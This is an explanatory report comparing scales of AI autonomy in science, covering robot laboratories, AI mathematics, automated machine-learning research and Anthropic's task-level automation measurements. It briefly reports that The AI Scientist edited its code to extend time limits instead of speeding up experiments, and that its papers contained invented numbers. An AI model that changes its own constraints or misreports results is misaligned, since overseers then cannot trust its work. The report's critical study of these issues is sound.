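The comparison has some weaknesses. Smith and colleagues took the earlier record from the other group's paper and did not repeat it in their own laboratory. The $422 figure also comes from reactions that people prepared by hand in small tubes, because reactions in tubes get more oxygen and yield more. On the robots' plates the same mixture yielded only 0.29 grams a litre, compared with roughly 0.25 for the earlier record. Another of GPT-5's mixtures yielded 0.72 grams a litre on the plates, although its repeats varied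 widely.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. The largest jump came in round 3, just after people had improved the DNA and the cell contents and given the model new tools and the rival paper. Nobody ran the old mixtures and a simpler search program under the same new conditions, which would have separated these effects. There is better evidence for GPT-5's chemical knowledge. Before it saw the rival paper, it had suggested several of the inexpensive ingredients that proved important in that paper.

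Within a round, GPT-5 and the robots closed the loop. People handled supplies but, unlike with Robin, did not interpret results for the model or select its mixtures. The system therefore reaches Level 3 in a very narrow domain, one protein in one type of mixture. People also contributed to its improvement over the six rounds. OpenAI acknowledges that improving the protocol and handling the ingredients required human oversight.

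### Other language-model laboratories

*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) presents AutoDNA, a laboratory in which several language-model agents divide the work. In one project, they improved a method that uses enzymes to build DNA one unit at a time. When the yield was still too low, one agent prompted another to propose hypotheses. The agents then chose to add a detergent and use more of the enzyme and other ingredients. In a test sequence of eight units, the average success rate per step was 97.7%.

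That rate is less impressive for long sequences because the losses multiply. About 83% of strands would be complete after eight steps (0.977⁸), but only about 10% after 100. Still, the agents revised their recipe in response to results, as a Level 3 system must. They changed the ingredients as well as the amounts, so they had somewhat more freedom than a program that tunes a fixed list of settings.

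King lists other laboratories with similar abilities. Coscientist, a 2023 chemistry system separate from Google's Co-Scientist, used a language model to search documentation, write code and control laboratory equipment. King considers its ability to revise ideas limited. SAMPLE, from 2024, repeatedly designed, built and tested proteins, but only within a set of possibilities that people had defined. SAMPLE fits Level 3, while Coscientist is closer to Level 2 because it mostly carried out chemistry tasks that people gave it.

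A language model makes a laboratory easier to instruct, but it can also give the robots false commands. King notes that a false command is more serious than a false sentence in a report because it can break equipment, waste scarce materials or hurt someone. OpenAI and Ginkgo therefore checked every design with ordinary software before the robots could run it.

### What keeps a laboratory in one domain

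Both equipment and software limit what an automated laboratory can do. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of A-Lab's 17 clear failures. The usual remedy is to grind the powder again and heat it for longer or at a higher temperature. A-Lab had furnaces and a grinder, but its workflow did not let it send a sample through them a second time. Making the two extra compounds by hand required a step that A-Lab could not choose, but no new instrument.

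Ginkgo's equipment is more flexible. Each instrument sits on its own cart with a robot arm, and engineers can join the carts in different arrangements, so the laboratory can run several kinds of biological experiment at once. But nearly all of these experiments involve moving small amounts of liquid between standard-size plates, so new carts alone would not let the laboratory make a ceramic.

King told Robohub that drug research is easier to automate than materials science because liquids are easier to move than solids. Powders differ in density, hardness and how well they flow, so a dispenser that suits one may clog with another. A-Lab handles its samples in open air, so it cannot use materials that react with oxygen or moisture. Liquids cause trouble too, and Ginkgo's staff had to dilute some solutions so the dispenser could measure them accurately and change others because solid particles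 were forming in them.

Musslick and colleagues link such difficulties to *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that movement and perception, which people find easy, can be harder to automate than reasoning. Their examples are recording from inside a living brain and running social experiments. A language model can propose either kind of experiment as easily as a test of yeast growth, but no standard robot can carry out either.

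Automated laboratories also depend on staff for supplies and repairs. Kramer and colleagues note that people still bring robots their materials, and that the robots are expensive, hard for scientists to program and usually confined to protective boxes. A-Lab's stations had an average fault rate of 3.9% over a year and a half. If that rate applied to each experiment, the 17-day run would have had about 14 faults. People could fix one station while the others kept working. A laboratory with several unrelated sets of instruments would have more kinds of fault and need staff with more kinds of expertise.

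A machine that repaired itself would still have to work out why an experiment failed. If a sample does not contain the target, the recipe may be wrong, the furnace may have been too cool, or the target may not be stable at all. For three compounds that A-Lab failed to make, people later worked out that the predicted stability probably came from errors in the calculations. King says more autonomous systems will need to distinguish a failed theory from a failed experiment.

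The hardest limit to remove is the small set of experiment types that automated laboratories can run. Musslick and colleagues point out that programs for designing experiments search among options that people have defined, while new lines of research often need a completely new kind of intervention. According to Kramer and colleagues, inventing a new intervention automatically would require a formal description of what each instrument can do, software that plans an experiment from this description, and a program that translates the plan into commands for particular robots.

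Language models may provide some of this without a formal description, but they are unreliable even with established methods. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models can design DNA constructs and work out the laboratory procedures for making them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed about 31% of attempts at its highest effort setting, and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol passed 22%. These tasks are routine for molecular biologists, so an agent that often fails at them would need a great deal of checking before it could be trusted to invent new procedures.

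In the A-Lab dispute, for example, such an agent would have had to notice that X-rays could not distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one, look for a property that differed between them, and work out how to measure it. If the lab lacked the necessary instrument, someone would have had to buy it.

### How close any laboratory comes to Level 4

Breadth would require closed loops in at least two domains. Ginkgo's carts are the most promising hardware for this because engineers can rearrange them for different experiments, but the work with GPT-5 used only one procedure.

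GPT-5 came closest to setting its own goals when it requested new ingredients. Its requests changed the materials available to it, whereas Adam worked with the stores it was given. But the new ingredients still served the original goal of making the mixture cheaper. GPT-5 did not propose studying why a mixture worked instead, and the experiment gave it no opportunity to do so.

Genesis may eventually come closer. Tiukova and colleagues plan to give every known gene, protein and small molecule in yeast its own software agent, and to have a "virtual Research Agency" divide the laboratory's resources among these agents. If that agency could decide which parts of the cell to investigate next, Genesis would still study only yeast, but it would choose its own sub-questions within a field that people had assigned, which is how King interprets limited goal-setting.

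## Which level has AI reached in mathematics and in AI research?

AI systems have reached Level 3 in mathematics and AI research, the same level as the strongest automated laboratories. The systems in these two fields have produced far more impressive results than the laboratories and are closer to Level 4, partly because neither field needs robots, but people still choose nearly all the problems.

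### Fields without a laboratory

In mathematics and AI research, an agent can carry out the execution step as it does the others, by writing text or code. Mathematicians need no laboratory equipment, and a researcher who wants to compare two ways of training a language model can run both on a computer. Automated laboratories are held back by clogged powder dispensers, faulty furnaces and the short list of experiments they can run.

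The results are also easier to check. As King notes, mathematicians establish claims by proof rather than physical experiment, and a computer can verify a proof written in a formal language. The usual tool is a *proof assistant* such as Lean, in which a small core program checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier results, regardless of who wrote the proof or how convincing it looks.

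Lean only guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a person still has to check that this statement is the one mathematicians care about. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) gives 0 for 2 − 3, because the true answer is not a natural number. An author who forgets this could prove a true statement that is not the one they intended.

Machine-learning researchers rely on a weaker check, a score. A program can train a model, test it and compare its score with the previous best, without anyone having to interpret lab data such as X-ray patterns. But a higher score can be due to chance, or to a method that works well only on that test.

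Software is also easy to copy. A-Lab would have needed more furnaces to go much faster, whereas a company with enough computers can run thousands of copies of an agent at once. *AutoResearch AI* gives similar reasons why automation has advanced further in the computational and formal sciences. When checking takes almost no time or effort, even an agent that usually fails can be useful, because a computer can discard the failures.

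### OpenAI's mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that the 372 results solve or make substantial progress on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. That is roughly one result for every 11 problems.

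People did little while the model worked. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI estimated that each one took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

People did more before and after the AI's work. OpenAI supplied open problems, which mathematicians had already stated and thought worth solving. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports that the amount of verification varied between results and that OpenAI warned that those without a formal proof may contain mistakes. A proof assistant, which checks formal proofs, would reject one that depended on a mistake in the reasoning.

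OpenAI used far more computing on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. The famous question is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether the equations can break down, for instance by predicting an infinite speed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI resolved the problem by running about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours, and that a machine verified the result.

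The agents worked for a combined total of about 100 years and generated 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them full-time. No human team could have supervised this work line by line, but machine checking allowed mathematicians to trust the result without reading everything that led to it.

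This work fits Level 3. An agent that uses a proof assistant runs a closed loop in which it tries a step, checks whether the proof assistant accepts it, and uses the outcome to choose the next one. Without a proof assistant, the agent has to find its own mistakes, so the loop is less reliable but still closed. The agent can also write up the result, which covers the communication step that many robot scientists leave to people.

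The 722 papers cover many branches of mathematics. They still count as one domain if a new domain requires different kinds of hypothesis, instruments and checks, because results in geometry, number theory and theoretical computer science all need a proof. The release therefore shows great breadth within one domain, which does not raise the level on the six-level scale.

Goal-setting is less clear. Mathematicians usually prove a theorem by first proving smaller results, called *lemmas*. Choosing a lemma to try is a little like choosing a sub-question, and 10,000 agents can hardly cooperate on one problem without dividing it up. But a lemma is usually a means to a proof someone else asked for. If it counted as the system's own goal, any program that breaks a problem into parts would be setting goals.

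Douglas Lenat's AM ("automated mathematician"), the 1970s predecessor of EURISKO, did choose its own topics. It started with basic concepts about sets, combined them into new ones and pursued those that its rules rated as interesting, which led it to the idea of prime numbers. King describes both programs as attempts to generate concepts and conjectures, and considers it an unsolved problem how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not specify. AM could not prove its conjectures. OpenAI's agents can prove very hard theorems, but in the published work people set the problems.

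### Two grades for each result

The six-level scale gives an easy proof and a historic one the same level if the machine did the same share of the work. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) distinguishes them by giving each result a letter for autonomy and a number for mathematical significance. The paper comes from the team behind Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent.

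| Autonomy | Significance |
|---|---|
| H: mainly human work, with minor help from AI | 0: negligible novelty |
| C: collaboration, with essential contributions from both | 1: minor novelty |
| A: essentially autonomous work by AI | 2: publishable research |
| | 3: major advance |
| | 4: landmark breakthrough |

The two columns are independent, so a result can have any letter with any number. Feng and colleagues graded one of Aletheia's papers A2. The paper calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry, and the AI produced the mathematics without human help. Feng and colleagues graded none of their results 3 or 4. They also recommended publishing each result with a card that records the important prompts and answers, so that readers can judge the autonomy grade for themselves.

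Aletheia also shows how much work checking can be without a proof assistant. One part of the agent proposes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, another looks for errors and a third revises it. The team ran it on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians graded 200 candidate solutions and found that 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask, while the other 50 relied on loose or mistaken wording in the problem. The graders therefore had to read about 15 solutions for every useful one, and a proof assistant would not have filtered out the 50 that correctly answered the wrong question.

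On the Aletheia grades, most of OpenAI's October results would earn an A because each came from one prompt, though their significance would vary. The Navier–Stokes result is surely a 4 for significance, but its letter depends on how much OpenAI's staff guided the agents. AI mathematics thus went from 2 to 4 for significance within 2026, while its place on the six-level scale stayed the same. The letter does not depend on who chose the problem, so a result can be graded essentially autonomous even if a person found the question, stated it precisely and explained why it mattered.

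### The AI Scientist

Machine-learning research has the full discovery cycle, including experiments, and all of it can run on computers. The best-known attempt to automate it is The AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI and academic colleagues introduced in 2024. The first version worked as follows:

1. People supplied a template, a small working program that trained one kind of model and plotted the results.
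2. A language model proposed ideas for changing the program, rated each one for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searched published papers to rule out ideas that others had already tried.
3. A coding assistant edited the program and ran an experiment. The language model read the results, took notes and planned the next experiment, up to a fixed number.
4. It wrote a paper with figures and references.
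5. Another set of prompts had a language model review the paper by the standards of a machine-learning conference. The system could use the reviews when it proposed further ideas.

Each paper cost about $15. The developers also reported that when experiments exceeded the time limit, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

The second version, from 2025, needs no template. It runs several versions of an experiment in parallel, continues with the promising ones and tries to fix those that fail. A model that can interpret images checks the figures. Sakana AI submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance,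 and Sakana AI withdrew it as planned. The paper reported that a method meant to help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways had not worked.

This was a real test with independent judges, but its result is easy to overinterpret. People had picked the three papers from a larger number. Workshops also accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference, and this one specifically invited negative results. Sakana AI's own reviewers thought none of the three papers would have met the main conference's standard.

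Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the first version independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. Its literature search relied on simple keywords, and it classed well-known methods as new. In one experiment meant to save energy, the system reported better accuracy but used more computing power. The papers had a median of five references, most of them old, and some contained invented numbers or placeholder text. Beel and colleagues still saw the system as a considerable advance because it could produce a full paper for a few dollars and a few hours of human work.

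Later systems of this type include Agent Laboratory, AI-Researcher, ARIS and NanoResearch. *AutoResearch AI* warns against treating a complete pipeline as evidence of scientific autonomy. It finds current systems good at searching, coding and drafting, and much weaker at validating results, rejecting poor directions and handling the unexpected. The nine Claude agents that worked on Anthropic's supervision problem were more successful than these pipelines, but people had given them a good problem and a scoring rubric, an advantage The AI Scientist lacked.

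The AI Scientist reaches Level 3 because it runs a closed loop in one domain and the level has no minimum standard of quality. It also meets part of the second condition for Level 4. Given only a general area, it decides what question to ask, which Adam could not do and OpenAI's mathematical agents were not asked to do. On a generous reading, this is a limited ability to set its own goals. However, its choices were often poor, and it did not compare its options very well when it mistook an old method for a new one. It still lacks breadth, like the imaginary robot that chooses its own questions but studies only yeast.

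### Rating AI development task by task

AI companies do not publish most of their research, and much of it is more like running a factory than writing a paper. Staff clean data, write code, monitor training runs that last for weeks and keep thousands of chips working. The research organisation Epoch AI has proposed rating all of this work task by task.

Economists already track automation in this way, using O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy and the tasks each involves. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that O\*NET's descriptions are too vague for AI research. One task listed for computer scientists is to analyse problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything they do. Epoch AI therefore compiled more than 60 narrower tasks in six categories. The category for running things includes monitoring training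 runs, maintaining computer clusters and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI listed two parts of a task separately if they seemed likely to be automated at very different times.

Each task receives a rating from 0 to 5. Anthropic later adopted the ratings as "automation levels", AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing useful | The whole task |
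| AL1, marginal | Occasionally helps with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text | The whole task, in much the same way as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the work and review everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large parts of the task | Direct it closely, make the decisions and join the parts together |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
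| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI's staff used their own judgement to make the first ratings, which they describe as quite subjective. They also note that the list is based on how people do research now. An AI system might not need to write a memo for its colleagues, and future systems might make progress in ways that are not on the list.

The AL ratings resemble the six-level scale but apply to a single task, which may be as small as drawing a graph. Levels 3 to 5 of the six-level scale concern the whole discovery cycle. A program that draws perfect graphs without help would therefore be at AL5 for that task but at Level 1 or 2 on the six-level scale.

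AI could rate highly on every task without closing the loop, if a person still had to decide which task came next. It would also be useful to record, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest, the lines of research in which AI leads every task. These could be much rarer than the ratings for separate tasks imply. If a project had five independent tasks and AI had a 26% probability of leading each one, it would lead all five in about 0.1% of such projects (0.26⁵). In practice, the tasks that AI leads probably cluster in certain projects, which would make the figure higher.

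### Claude's rating of its own work

The 26% in that example is a real measurement from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The paper presents ways of tracking the share of AI development done by AI, how well people oversee it and how companies divide their computing power. The first measurement uses Epoch AI's levels. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none of the measured work was at AL5. By subtraction, roughly two thirds was at AL3, with people still making the decisions and joining the parts.

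The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work logs, Slack messages and other documents. It organised them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, of which 378 were at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

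Claude was therefore both the subject of the measurement and the judge. Using a separate model as the judge guards against some errors, but two similar models could misread a document in the same way. The written record may also favour AI, because an agent's work is logged in detail while a decision two researchers make over lunch may go unrecorded. Anthropic could estimate these errors by asking people to rate a random sample of the same tasks. It describes the measurements as prototypes and plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk-assessment teams have.

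The growth since February is more convincing than the exact percentage, because a judge that is always too generous would raise both figures. But a threshold can exaggerate growth. If 25 out of 100 tasks are just short of AL4 and a new model does each one slightly better, the share that AI leads could rise by 25 percentage points. The list of tasks also comes from July, so it may describe the work of February less accurately.

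Under Epoch AI's definition of AL4, a person still makes the general request, and AI decides how to fulfil it. Pistillo and colleagues interpret the level as probably meaning that people no longer have to make the detailed decisions on the way to a goal. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains the move from AL3 to AL4 as a shift to AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Epoch AI's definition requires less than that, so the 26% is good evidence that Claude decided how to reach a goal, but it doesn't show how often Claude chose the goal.

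METR's independent assessment of Anthropic supports the view that AI research is not yet fully autonomous. According to a summary by Globaia, METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers spoke of "signs of life". METR estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026, mainly by helping researchers.

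Anthropic has a strong reason to reduce the human share further. Pistillo and colleagues quote its finding that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for people. Without those waits, the same sessions could finish in about a fifth of the time. As a company automates more steps, the remaining human steps account for more of the delay, so the pressure to automate them grows. This process would end in *recursive self-improvement*, which Anthropic defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable.

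Most of Anthropic's AI development is at Level 2 on the six-level scale. Claude does many important parts of the research, while people choose the problems and connect the parts. Some projects are at Level 3, including the work on supervision, in which agents chose and ran the experiments.

### Agents' workdays and contributors' ratings

Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent labour for every human workday, but they caution that it is unclear how such quantities relate to progress. Agents can work for days on something that turns out to be useless.

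The value of this labour also depends on how reliable the agents are. An agent that completed half of its tasks would be useful if someone caught its failures, but too unreliable for a long unsupervised project. If a project needed three such tasks in a row, the agent would complete all three only about one time in eight. Agents can reduce this problem by detecting a failure and trying again, as they can with a formal proof, but subtle errors in a training run are harder to notice.

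A count of workdays does not determine a level on the six-level scale, because agents might spend the time on whole research cycles (Level 3) or on separate tasks that people give them one at a time (Level 2).

A Chinese team has published ratings by the people who did the work. It built a fairly small language model with about 7.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and released the model with its data and training code. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that each researcher directed groups of agents during development, from preparing data to deployment. The agents shared tested scripts and notes from earlier debugging, and quick tests showed them and the researchers whether the model was improving.

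Nine core contributors then assessed how independently the agents had worked. They rated the agents as more independent in running experiments, monitoring and deployment than in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms, which they said depended more on human judgement. This is a small sample from one project, and the contributors were assessing a workflow they had helped to build.

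One of the team's experiments suggests why design is harder to automate. It compared six versions of the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the others. In three of them, some layers related each word only to nearby ones, which saves time. The version with the most of these layers was the fastest and had an error measure of 1.93, the same as the standard design. Another version was slightly slower but had a lower error, 1.92. An agent could have run the six tests, but somebody had to think of the six versions, and choosing the fastest meant deciding that speed mattered more than a tiny gain in accuracy.

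ZGCM-1's workflow as a whole is at Level 2, though some of the experiments run in closed loops. The report describes agents that carry out tasks, inspect the feedback and try again, while researchers direct the larger project.

### Is there still no system at Level 4?

In 2023, Kramer and colleagues stated that no existing system had reached Level 4. Mathematics and AI research offer the strongest grounds for doubting this. They are different domains by any reasonable definition, because mathematics relies on proofs and AI research relies on training runs and scores. A single system that ran closed loops in both would have the breadth that Level 4 requires, without any laboratory equipment.

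General-purpose models make this plausible. The same model can write a proof and a training program, and an engineer can give it a proof assistant for the first and a computer cluster for the second. Whether this makes one system or two depends on what counts as part of the system. If the system is only the language model, covering both fields takes almost no extra work. If it also includes the tools, instructions and checks, then a mathematics agent and a research agent are two Level 3 systems with a common component. The table requires a system to automate the cycle in multiple domains, which fits the second reading better because a language model cannot run an experiment without tools.

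The published evidence does not show that a single AI system has run the whole research cycle in both mathematics and AI research. OpenAI's published results concern mathematics and theoretical computer science, while Anthropic's supervision project involved only AI research.

Goal-setting remains the larger gap. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI supplied the 4,000 problems, and Anthropic chose the supervision problem and the rubric. The AI Scientist chose its own questions, but it works in only one field, and the questions were often not worth asking. The most capable systems therefore had little chance to set goals, and The AI Scientist, which did set them, was much less capable.

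"No existing system" still accurately describes what developers have demonstrated in public. It has become a weaker statement about what AI can do, because the most capable systems worked on problems that people assigned and were not free to choose others. It also depends on what companies disclose. OpenAI's mathematical model, for example, was unreleased when its results appeared. In a field that needs only software, a company could build and use a Level 4 system well before anyone outside could confirm it.

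## Why do published scales disagree about the same system?

Two researchers can agree on what a laboratory does and still give it different levels. King and Zenil's OECD essay puts robot scientists at the fourth level of its scale, while Kramer and colleagues, who include King, list them at Level 3, along with A-Lab, the Berkeley laboratory that makes inorganic compounds. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) cites A-Lab as an example of full autonomy, the highest level of its scale, although people chose the compounds A-Lab had to make.

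The disagreement over robot scientists is mostly about numbering. Both scales describe the same closed-loop machine, which needs people for little more than supplies, but King and Zenil put it at Level 4, while Kramer and colleagues put it at Level 3. King and Zenil use Level 3 for a system that can choose or build a model to fit the data but works with hypotheses that people supply. Kramer and colleagues have no separate level for such a system, and their Level 4 covers breadth and goal-setting.

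The two schemes match closely at Levels 0 to 2, so one can't convert between them by subtracting one. At the top level, both require research without human intervention, but King and Zenil also expect the system to be at least the equal of a human scientist. Level 4 of the six-level scale has no counterpart in King and Zenil's scheme.

The disagreement over A-Lab is about what "independent" means. Le Houx designed his scale, BASE, for shared facilities that produce intense beams of X-rays or neutrons for visiting scientists. At BASE Level 5, a system forms hypotheses, tests them and updates its model without people. This fairly describes how A-Lab chose recipes, if a recipe counts as a hypothesis. But Le Houx also associates Level 5 with "unconstrained curiosity-driven discovery", and A-Lab worked through an assigned list. He rates A-Lab at Level 5 only in passing, while arguing that shared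 facilities should not aim for that level, so his rating is weak evidence that A-Lab meets the full definition.

### What each scale measures

Three more scales show how much the definitions can differ. Takahashi's *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation* (2024) has seven levels, numbered 0 to 6. Angelos Angelopoulos and co-authors at the University of North Carolina define five levels for laboratory robots, A1 to A5. Healthcare in Europe's *Turning labs into "discovery factories" with AI and robotics* (2024) summarises them. King published a new scale in 2026.

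| Scale | What it measures | Where the loop closes | Where goal-setting enters | A-Lab's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Zenil, 2023 | How much input and work research still needs from people | Level 4 | Level 5, by implication | 4 |
| Kramer and colleagues (the six-level scale) | How much of the discovery cycle runs by itself, and in how many domains | Level 3 | Level 4, to a limited extent | 3 |
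| Takahashi, 2024 | What people must supply before the system can start | Level 2 | Level 5 for the measure of success, Level 6 for the aim | 2 or 3 |
| Angelopoulos and co-authors, 2024 | Who does the laboratory work and copes with surprises | Not specified | Not specified | A3 |
| Le Houx (BASE), 2026 | Who runs the measurements and who interprets them | Level 2 for simple signals, Level 5 for hypotheses | Level 5 | 5 |
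| King, 2026 | How much people intervene in the research | Level 3 | Level 4 for subsidiary questions, Level 5 for important problems | 3 |

Only Kramer and colleagues and Le Houx have published a level for A-Lab. The other entries in the last column come from applying each scale's definitions to what A-Lab did. For example, A-Lab is at A3 because its robots ran whole experiments but people had to deal with faults.

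The Liverpool mobile chemist and a yeast project by King's group are both at Level 3 of the six-level scale, which does not separate optimisation from the search for understanding. Takahashi's scale makes that distinction. Each step up his scale removes something that people had to supply at the level below. He puts the mobile chemist at his Level 2, where people supply the range of options and a measure of success, and the machine searches by experiment. At his Level 3, the machine also proposes and tests changes to a model, but people fix the form that the model can take. His example is the yeast project, in which a robot deleted genes to find out where the model was wrong. A-Lab is a borderline case on his scale because it mainly searches for recipes but also builds up a record of chemical reactions, which could count as a model.

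At Takahashi's Level 4, a system can put something into its hypotheses that its designers did not provide for. He compares this with the discovery of Neptune. The known planets could not explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so astronomers proposed an unseen one, which observers then found. King's yeast system could not have done this, because its programmers had fixed the types of model and the genes it could delete. Takahashi places The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's automated machine-learning researcher, at Level 4 in one narrow area because it writes its ideas in ordinary language. The AI Scientist therefore ranks above the yeast system on his scale, even though the yeast system experimented on living cells.

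Takahashi deliberately leaves the difficulty of the problem and the quality of the work out of his scale. In principle, an artificial cell that developed its own way of representing its surroundings could reach his Level 6, in a broad sense, without being clever.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), by contrast, combine autonomy with skill in *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists*. On their scale, a Level 3 system works at the standard of an undergraduate or master's student, a Level 4 system approaches a professor, and a Level 5 system surpasses people. Systems at Level 3 and above must also do physical experiments. OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model solved or made progress on hundreds of open problems, but without robots it could not get past Level 2 on their scale.

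Speed matters on the BASE scale. The detectors at an X-ray facility often record patterns that mean nothing until a computer has reconstructed the object. At BASE Level 3, a system must interpret these patterns quickly enough to act on them while the sample is changing. Le Houx expresses this as

total delay ≤ *t* / κ

where *t* is the time in which the sample changes noticeably and κ is a safety factor of at least 10. Suppose a crack grows by 1 micrometre a second and the scientist wants to see details of 0.1 micrometres. The crack moves that far in 100 milliseconds, so the system has at most 10 milliseconds to record an image, transfer it, interpret it and adjust the equipment. Transferring one 100-megabyte image over a standard 10-gigabit network takes about 80 milliseconds. The system can then only watch, which is BASE Level 1. With a slower crack, the same equipment and software could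 be at BASE Level 3. A-Lab has no such deadline, because its finished powders do not change while the software analyses them.

Some of these differences are reasonable because the scales have different purposes. Takahashi acknowledges that the number and order of the middle levels are partly arbitrary, and he chose his levels as a roadmap for technology. Le Houx wants to help facilities judge risk and decide who is liable when an agent breaks something. Visiting scientists at these facilities typically have 48 to 96 hours with the equipment, too little to train an agent on it, so he cares whether a system works immediately. That would matter much less to a laboratory that owns its robots.

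The shared numbers still cause confusion. *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) puts self-driving laboratories as a class at Level 3 of a scale made for that field, while Le Houx treats "self-driving laboratory" as another name for BASE Level 5. *Position* (2025) has four levels, 0 to 3, and puts the closed loop at Level 2 and a laboratory that keeps learning and improving itself at Level 3. A grant application that promised "a Level 3 laboratory" could therefore mean equipment that already exists or something nobody has built.

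### One forecast, several meanings

Participants in the 2020 workshop on the Nobel Turing Challenge estimated that Levels 2 and 3 would be in wide use in five years (2025), Level 4 in 10 to 15 years (2030 to 2035), and Level 5 in 20 to 30 years (2040 to 2050).

On King and Zenil's scale, the estimate for Level 4 means that closed-loop robot scientists will be common by 2035. Such machines already exist, so laboratories only have to buy or build more of them. On the six-level scale, the same estimate means that systems able to work in several domains and set some of their own goals will be common by then. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a system, so developers would have to invent one and laboratories would have to adopt it in about four to nine years from late 2026.

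The meaning of the Level 5 estimate also depends on the scale. On both of those scales, Level 5 means science without human intervention. On Takahashi's scale, people still supply the aim of the research at Level 5, and a machine that chooses its own aim is at Level 6, for which the workshop gave no date. Takahashi attended the workshop and first thought of his scale there, so even its participants may have had different levels in mind.

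The forecast's first deadline has passed, and whether the forecast was right depends on which scale defines Level 3. King and Zenil's Level 3 requires software that can select a good model for a set of data. Coding agents that try several models and compare them were widely available by 2025, so by this definition the forecast was roughly right. Level 3 of the six-level scale requires a closed loop covering the whole discovery cycle. Only a small minority of laboratories had one by then, so by this definition the forecast was too optimistic.

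A forecast is easier to check if it names a specific ability instead of a level of automation. For example, someone could predict that by 2035 half of new drug-screening laboratories will let software choose each batch of compounds. This prediction would mean the same thing even if the scales changed.

### The case against a single level

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, had doubts about levels long before anyone applied them to science. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using them. It argued that levels focus attention on the computer, although the results depend on how the computer and its operators work together. A single level also suggests a fixed division of work, but the division can change during a mission and differ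 between functions. The board wanted designers to specify which decisions people make and which the machine makes, at each stage and for each person involved.

The same problem arises in laboratories. Level 3 fits the work GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots did within each round of protein experiments, but not the six-month project as a whole, because people changed the set-up between rounds.

King wants to keep levels but restrict what they measure. His 2026 scale covers only human intervention:

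| King's level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no scientific autonomy | Only the calculations and searches that people request | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1, task autonomy | One bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task, provide the data and interpret the result |
| 2, workflow autonomy | Several connected tasks, possibly including proposals for experiments | Choose among proposals, pass information along and approve steps |
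| 3, closed-loop autonomy | Selects and runs experiments and updates a model | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4, research-programme autonomy | Raises subsidiary questions and pursues them within a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and times for review |
| 5, open-ended autonomy | Finds important problems and invents concepts and methods | Nothing that the discovery process depends on |

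Unlike the six-level scale, King's doesn't require a system to work in several domains. King instead wants researchers to report six qualities separately: *generality* (breadth), capability, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk. The robot that chooses its own questions but studies only yeast meets only half of the six-level scale's definition of Level 4, but it could be at Level 4 on King's scale, with low generality, if yeast counts as a broad enough field.

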